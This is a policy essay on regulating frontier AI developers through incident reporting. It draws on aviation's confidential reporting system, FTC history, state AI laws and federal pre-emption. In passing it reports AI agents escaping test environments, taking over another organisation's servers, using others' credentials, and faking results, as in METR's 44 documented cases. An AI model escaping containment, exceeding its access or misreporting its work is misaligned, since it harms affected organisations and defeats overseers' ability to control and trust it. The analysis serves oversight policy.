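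A company that reports an incident supplies evidence against itself. California's lawsuit, for example, relies partly on OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times. OpenAI's candid account of May and June also led to the Axios headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Suppose a developer finds an incident that nobody outside knows about. Let R be what it expects to lose by reporting it, in legal costs, lost customers and bad publicity. Let H be what it would lose if it said nothing and somebody found out, and let p be the chance of that. Reporting is the cheaper choice if

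R < pH

If reporting an incident would cost a developer $30 million, exposure would cost it $150 million and the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, then silence costs $15 million on average, half as much as reporting. Reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure were above 20 per cent.

Officials can change this by making reporting cheaper, concealment more expensive or exposure more likely. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million has little effect in this example. Even if an exposed developer were certain to pay it, it would add only $100,000 to the average cost of concealment.

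OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the July attack, because Hugging Face had already announced it and had the name of an OpenAI server in its records. Anthropic could probably have said nothing about a message in a police department's spam folder without facing consequences. It disclosed the message, and received public criticism from the police and a warning from the White House. Both responses were understandable, but another developer that had made a similar discovery may have wrongly concluded that it should keep quiet. KQED pointed out in July that nobody in government knew how often other developers' models had escaped without the companies mentioning it.

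### How aviation gets people to report

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain in much the same way. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

The FAA set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So since 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has collected the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA pays for the system, and pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all use it.

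A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, sends NASA a report with the pilot's name on a detachable strip. Experts read the report and may call the pilot to ask questions. NASA then stamps the strip with the date and sends it back, keeping no copy of the name. It warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards and puts many of the reports, without names, in a public database.

The protection has strict limits. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names still on them. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record it, but will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had not committed another in the previous five years.

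The system has received more than two million reports and now gets roughly 100,000 a year. NASA warns that the number of reports on a problem doesn't show how often it happens, because reporting is voluntary and people have more reason to report when they fear a penalty. The reports are still useful for finding hazards, since a badly drawn chart that has confused 20 pilots will probably confuse another.

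AI developers could use a similar system for their employees. Whistleblower laws protect engineers who report their company's wrongdoing, but they aren't designed for engineers who want to admit their own mistakes. The person who advised on 27 June that the test could continue might have a lot to teach on-call staff at other companies, but has good reason not to speak publicly. An independent body could take that person's account in confidence.

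Confidentiality would be harder to keep than in aviation, where a report from one of many thousands of pilots is difficult to trace. There are only a few frontier developers, and people in the industry would often recognise an incident from its details.

### When protection becomes impunity

Many employees might report honestly if they expected no punishment. Protecting companies from punishment is riskier, because a company can cause enormous damage and plan its disclosures with lawyers. The US government made the mistake of protecting companies in 1906, when meatpackers became immune from prosecution because they had answered the Bureau of Corporations' questions.

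A newer case from aviation shows how a disclosure programme can give officials an excuse not to act against a company they are friendly with. The FAA has a separate programme for companies, under which an airline that promptly admits and fixes a violation normally avoids a fine. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines admitted that it had missed mandatory crack inspections on 46 planes. It was supposed to ground the planes until it had inspected them, but it kept flying them for about another week. An FAA supervisor who was friendly with the airline accepted the disclosure anyway. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and in 2009 Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

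An AI developer could misuse protection in the same way, by reporting every escape within a day, receiving immunity for each one and never paying for better containment. It would also be unfair to victims if a developer's report prevented them from suing. Hugging Face did nothing to deserve its repair costs and shouldn't have to bear them to make OpenAI more forthcoming.

But the case for punishing every incident is also weak. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information get more scrutiny than those that don't. If the most open developer also gets the most lawsuits, the others will write less down. The best compromise is to protect what a company writes to explain an incident, but keep the company liable for the incident itself.

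Congress has already protected companies that report cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Under a 2022 law, nobody can use a company's report to the government as evidence in court, or sue over the act of reporting. The law doesn't extend this protection to the company's ordinary logs and emails. The European Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but this promise is much weaker because the Commission can still use what it learns.

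### Combining speed, candour and accountability

A short deadline works only if a company can tell quickly whether it applies. Under the state laws, an engineer must decide whether a model was deceptive and whether the risk of catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena say this often requires the information that a report is supposed to produce. A plainer rule would cover any agent that leaves its test environment or uses someone else's password without permission, whether or not it does any harm. The developer could have 24 hours to warn the organisation affected and 72 hours to send officials a few lines. This would be very little paperwork, even for the 80 or so cases OpenAI has admitted to.

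A fuller account of the causes could follow within about 60 days, as in the EU code, and this is the document to protect. The developer should lose the protection if it reported late, lied, or had already reported the same fault and failed to fix it. A state can't offer this protection by itself, because California, for example, can't stop the FTC or Florida from using a report. Congress would have to pass the law, and even a federal law couldn't bind the European Commission.

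Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine their reports and leave out names. That would protect companies, but customers couldn't tell which developer keeps losing control of its agents. A regulator could instead publish each developer's number of incidents with a short description of each, leaving out only the victims' names, which Anthropic withheld in October at some victims' request. But a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. The regulator would therefore need to say how each incident came to light, because ten escapes that a developer caught itself are less worrying than two that victims had to report to it.

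A company's own explanation of the worst incidents isn't enough, even a protected one. METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping from tests or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants developers to track such cases and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work. These researchers should be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

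This would give investigators more than METR and Redwood had in August, but developers could still refuse or set the same limits as OpenAI. A law could require an outside investigation whenever an agent takes control of another organisation's systems, and let the investigators decide which dates and decisions to examine. They should also be able to get the victim's logs and interview the developer's staff. American law already bars the use of National Transportation Safety Board reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Under the same rule, AI investigators could write that a manager should have stopped the test, and their report couldn't be used as evidence in a victim's lawsuit for damages. Victims could still use the underlying records to prove their case.

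## When the method works and when it fails

Better incident reports would tell officials what went wrong, but a developer could still read the findings and carry on as before. Railroads, factories and software companies have sometimes changed their conduct under this kind of pressure and sometimes ignored it. Their record suggests six conditions for success, which officials can test before they rely on the method:

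| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Officials can verify what a company tells them | Pick one figure from the company's report and try to confirm it from records the company doesn't control |
| Their staff can interpret it | Give staff two developers' raw test results without the names, and see whether they and outside experts agree on which model is more dangerous |
| Somebody can punish or reward the company | Look for a customer, insurer, investor or employee who changed a decision because of an earlier report |
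| A lawsuit is winnable and expensive | Multiply the likely cost of losing by the chance of losing, and compare the result with the company's annual revenue |
| Pressure can work in time | Compare the time from the first request to a repair with the time until the harm becomes permanent |
| The agency can survive the companies' political response | Count the votes or signatures needed to take away its powers |

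### Why these conditions matter

If officials can't check a company's report, the company may find it easier to improve the report than its conduct. Officials can check compute figures against suppliers' records, but they usually have to rerun a test to check its result. Regular access to a company's files helps with both. Van Loo, a law professor, argues in *The Missing Regulatory State* (2019) that American regulators collect too little information from businesses, and that the FTC has "untapped power" to monitor large technology companies. He cites a study in which more frequent factory inspections cut the pollution reaching nearby neighbourhoods by 2.7 per cent. The improvement was small, and the factories were also subject to binding pollution limits.

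Officials who can't interpret a company's answers will ask poor questions and accept poor explanations. Agencies can also take on too much. *Outpost Years for a Start-Up Agency* (Winerman and Kovacic, 2010) describes how the FTC tackled oil, steel, tobacco, film and radio in the early 1920s with fewer than 320 staff, about 35 of them litigators. The FTC often explained its decisions so briefly that it had trouble defending them in court. The EU's AI Office has a small safety staff and could make the same mistake by opening cases against several developers at once.

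Pressure from an audience can partly make up for a weak threat of a lawsuit. Massachusetts water suppliers cut their violations after they had to mail reports to customers, even though those customers couldn't switch supplier. But an AI developer's customers have little reason to punish it for a risk that falls mostly on strangers, so the legal threat has to be stronger. For that threat to work in the compliance model, a suit would have to be fairly likely, winnable and expensive. The EU's maximum fine may be large enough, but the American states' fines for breaking their transparency laws are too small, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI is still undecided.

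The method needs time to work, and nothing else can make up for a lack of it. The Massachusetts railroads took about six years after the Revere collision to bring the air brake into general use, and passengers were in danger throughout. A developer can correct a misleading advertisement in a day, but if it lets anyone download a dangerous model, it can't get the copies back, whatever officials publish afterwards. Officials should therefore apply the tests to each problem separately, because the same developer may respond well to pressure over its advertising but too late to pressure over its model releases.

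### Which companies keep their promises

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. A company can promise to do this and then change very little. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied a sample of American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which kinds of enforcement went with better compliance after plants had committed to police themselves.

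Plants were more likely to keep their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made those commitments without an explicit threat of punishment. Short and Toffel argue that enforcement can strengthen or weaken managers' own belief that they ought to comply. A manager who made a promise only to avoid a fine may do as little as possible once the threat has passed. Another possible explanation, which is hard to rule out in a study like this, is that regulators threatened the plants they trusted least.

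Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to keep their promises. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found a similar difference in accidental pollution. On average, plants that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic chemicals, and regulators scrutinized them less. But Toffel and Short found no evidence of improvement among plants with a history of violations.

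The compliance model is therefore incomplete, because it predicts whether a company will agree to a request but not whether it will do what it agreed to when nobody is watching. A regulator who wanted more than signatures on the White House accord would have to check what the companies had done. Officials with a small budget might do better to spend it on regular inspections than on warnings. Short told Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs", and The Midas Project did this when it compared OpenAI's documents.

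Short and Toffel don't think self-regulation can replace ordinary enforcement. The plants they studied still had to meet legal limits if they broke their promises, but an AI developer that abandons a safety promise may have no binding rule left to follow.

### The meatpackers and the FTC

Companies can also respond to pressure by attacking the agency's powers, as the meatpackers did when the FTC investigated them. The same industry had embarrassed the FTC's predecessor in 1906.

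President Woodrow Wilson ordered the investigation in 1917. In June 1918 the FTC told him that the government's wartime food administration was allowing the five largest packers "unreasonably high" profits, two and a quarter to three times their prewar level. Herbert Hoover, who ran the food administration, asked that the report be kept from the public. He had an obvious interest in this, since the report criticised limits his administration had set. According to a newspaper article, *Report Scores Packer Profits*, the FTC released the report to the Senate only after a resolution by Senator George Norris.

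The FTC published much more, including letters and telegrams from the packers' files. Swift & Company's *Analysis and Criticism of Part II of the Report* (1919) called the investigation "one-sided" and denied that the packers had a monopoly. Swift also complained that it had given the FTC free access to its files and that the FTC had then published its correspondence. Other companies could conclude that they should contest every request for documents in future investigations.

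The investigation nevertheless had results. The Federal Trade Commission (1920) devoted a volume to the five packers' expansion into produce and groceries. In February 1920 the packers accepted a court decree requiring them to leave the grocery trade and sell their stockyards. In 1921 Congress passed the Packers and Stockyards Act, which put the industry under the secretary of agriculture and gave him power to issue orders.

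According to *The Packers and Stockyards Act, 1921*, the same act took these matters away from the FTC, although the secretary could still ask it to investigate and report. The notes to the statute on CustomsMobile show that Congress replaced this restriction only in 1958. The packers ended up with a stronger regulator, so this was only a partial victory for them, but the agency that had exposed them could no longer pursue them on its own initiative.

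Companies may not even need a new law. Winerman writes in a later article that the FTC changed direction sharply in February 1925, when William Humphrey, a former congressman (not the judge who had granted the packers immunity), joined it. His arrival changed how the FTC used its legal powers, but not the powers themselves.

### The line-of-business reports

A company that makes tyres, chemicals and toys may publish one profit figure for all three, so outsiders can't tell whether its profits from tyres are unusually high. In the 1970s the FTC ordered hundreds of large companies to report their revenue, costs and profits for each line of business. *The FTC's Annual Line-of-Business Reporting Program*, a law review note, explains that the agency planned to publish totals for each line, not for each company.

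The companies objected to the burden, and many refused to comply. *In re FTC Corporate Patterns Report Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1977) lists Goodyear and the US Chamber of Commerce among the challengers. The FTC won on appeal the next year. It also needed approval for its questionnaire from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO approved it for the fourth time in April 1979, according to its *Views on the Benefits of the Federal Trade Commission's Line-of-Business Form* (1979).

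After losing in court, the companies got much of what they wanted from the U.S. Congress. In 1980 it restricted the reports to statistical use, let only sworn FTC staff read them, and barred the FTC from disclosing figures that identified a company, even to another federal agency. The FTC could still learn that tyre makers in general were unusually profitable, but it could no longer use one company's report to build a case against that company. A 2018 American Antitrust Institute history of the FTC's economists dates the "rise and fall" of the agency's systematic collection of financial data to 1939–1984.

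In the same law, Congress stopped the FTC from studying the insurance business, with certain exceptions, according to the notes to the FTC Act on CustomsMobile. The year before, FTC staff had published a report that put the average return on savings in whole-life policies at only 1.3 per cent. The report imposed no requirements, but it embarrassed an industry with many supporters in Congress.

The FTC had made many other enemies. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* (2024) says that a backlash against the FTC "threatened its very existence", and attributes this to the agency's attempts to break up large companies and write rules for whole industries. In 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, and the agency briefly closed. The institute generally opposes regulation, but it is probably right that reporting forms alone would not have caused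 this much anger.

One way to protect an AI investigator is therefore to keep it separate from any agency that writes rules or brings cases. The insurance study shows this might not be enough. An investigator created by statute would at least be harder to remove than the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members the Trump administration dismissed in January 2025 without needing a vote.

### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

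Developers that dislike California's transparency law can ask Congress to pre-empt it, which means passing a federal law that displaces it. Butler (2025), in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, wrote that AI companies had put hundreds of millions of dollars into political action committees that year. He runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes pre-emption.

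The companies also reasonably complain that states could define AI products differently or make conflicting demands. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that an industry group expects pre-emption to save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate is less convincing than the complaint because it depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

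In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state AI laws. Neither the order nor the proposed statement is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

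The administration has had more success with informal pressure. In February 2026 Utah legislators were considering a bill to make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill". The bill had cleared a committee in the lower house without dissent but died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in a primary and plans to try again. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, after the Justice Department and xAI sued but before any court ruled.

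Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) describes a White House framework from March that would bar states from regulating AI development but let them enforce general fraud and consumer protection laws. California could then argue that its lawsuit against OpenAI should continue, because the suit relies on such laws. The state would have a harder time saving SB 53, which applies only to AI developers.

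In June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have required safety plans and independent audits every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In exchange, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies build AI. Both the audits and the restriction on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). At a panel on 1 December, Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

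The two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan announced that she would change the bill to preserve stricter state laws. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte has not agreed, and Trahan may go ahead without him. As of early December she had not released the full text, and the state laws remained in force or on schedule to take effect.

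### Persuasion with orders in reserve

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described enforcement as a pyramid. Regulators start with persuasion at the base, where they should do most of their work. If a company doesn't cooperate, they send a warning letter, then seek civil and criminal penalties, and finally suspend or revoke its licence. They become lenient again when the company improves. Many managers will do the right thing if officials treat them as responsible people, but some will exploit a regulator who can only ask. If officials have a severe penalty in reserve, they can be polite to both kinds of manager.

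This fits Short and Toffel's results fairly well, because the regulator rarely has to mention the penalty. It also shows that the United States has few intermediate measures. Officials there can write to a developer or seek modest fines, and in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls that took Anthropic's best model offline. A developer may feel safe ignoring a letter if it thinks officials would never use such a drastic measure over a small problem. The EU's AI Act has more intermediate steps.

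Whether American officials need new powers to give orders depends mainly on whether the lawsuit condition is met. If California wins an injunction against OpenAI, the threat of another lawsuit could serve as the upper part of the enforcement pyramid. Otherwise, officials will have very little to use against developers they fail to persuade.

### Supervisors with discretion

Bank supervisors can read internal documents, interview employees and require changes without waiting for a crime or a new rule. Wills proposes supervising AI developers in the same way in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Congress or another legislature would forbid companies to train models above a compute threshold unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could attend internal meetings and ask about models unknown outside the company. They might begin by spreading good safety practices from one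 developer to another, and could later delay a release or revoke a licence if they found a serious risk.

Wills acknowledges that supervisors may become too friendly with companies that could pay them far more, or may use their discretion unfairly. Companies may also not know what they have to do, and spies may target the supervisors' files. In a longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he says governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job and the goal is important enough to justify the risks, and he thinks frontier AI meets both conditions.

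Supervision would largely solve the problem of verification, so the argument for it depends on whether the staff could interpret what they saw. A supervisor inside OpenAI in early July 2026 might have connected the compromised server with the agents' messages from May, which the company's own responders failed to do. But a supervisor without technical training would probably have accepted the responders' explanation. Wills suggests that governments could attract experts by offering public service and real decisions to make, even if they can't match the industry's salaries.

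### Licences or disclosure first

Advocates of licensing argue that some harms are too sudden or permanent for publicity to help. A licensing authority can block a model's release until the developer shows that the model is safe enough. The Trump administration considered a similar approach in May 2026, when its economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared the idea to the approval of new drugs, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. Trump's June order did not adopt it.

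A rough calculation shows why people disagree about whether to review models before release. Suppose that the delay from reviewing a model costs society $200 million in lost benefits, that one model in 1,000 would do $1 trillion of damage, and that the review would always catch it. If officials could prevent 90 per cent of that damage after release by publishing warnings and pressing the developer, the review would save an average of only $100 million per model, less than the delay costs. If they could prevent only half, it would save $500 million. The break-even point is 80 per cent. Nobody knows the real numbers, but the choice depends heavily on how much of the harm officials could still prevent or reverse through pressure after release.

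The attorneys general's agreement with OpenAI did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, and requiring a licence to release models would not have prevented it either. To prevent such an attack through licensing, officials would have to license training or testing, which would mean approving experiments whose dangers even the developer may not understand.

Defenders of transparency-first rules reply that nobody yet knows enough to write good orders. If a law required a particular safety test, companies might still be running it years after it had stopped being useful, and established developers might defend it because new competitors found it expensive. But disclosure laws can also entrench mistakes, as New York and Illinois may have done by copying SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

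Waiting to issue orders makes sense if officials use the time to collect facts they can verify, because the orders they eventually write will be better. But if they collect only what developers choose to say about themselves, they could wait for years and learn little. A legislature that starts with disclosure should therefore give officials the power from the outset to inspect records and repeat tests, and set a date for deciding whether to replace disclosure with orders.
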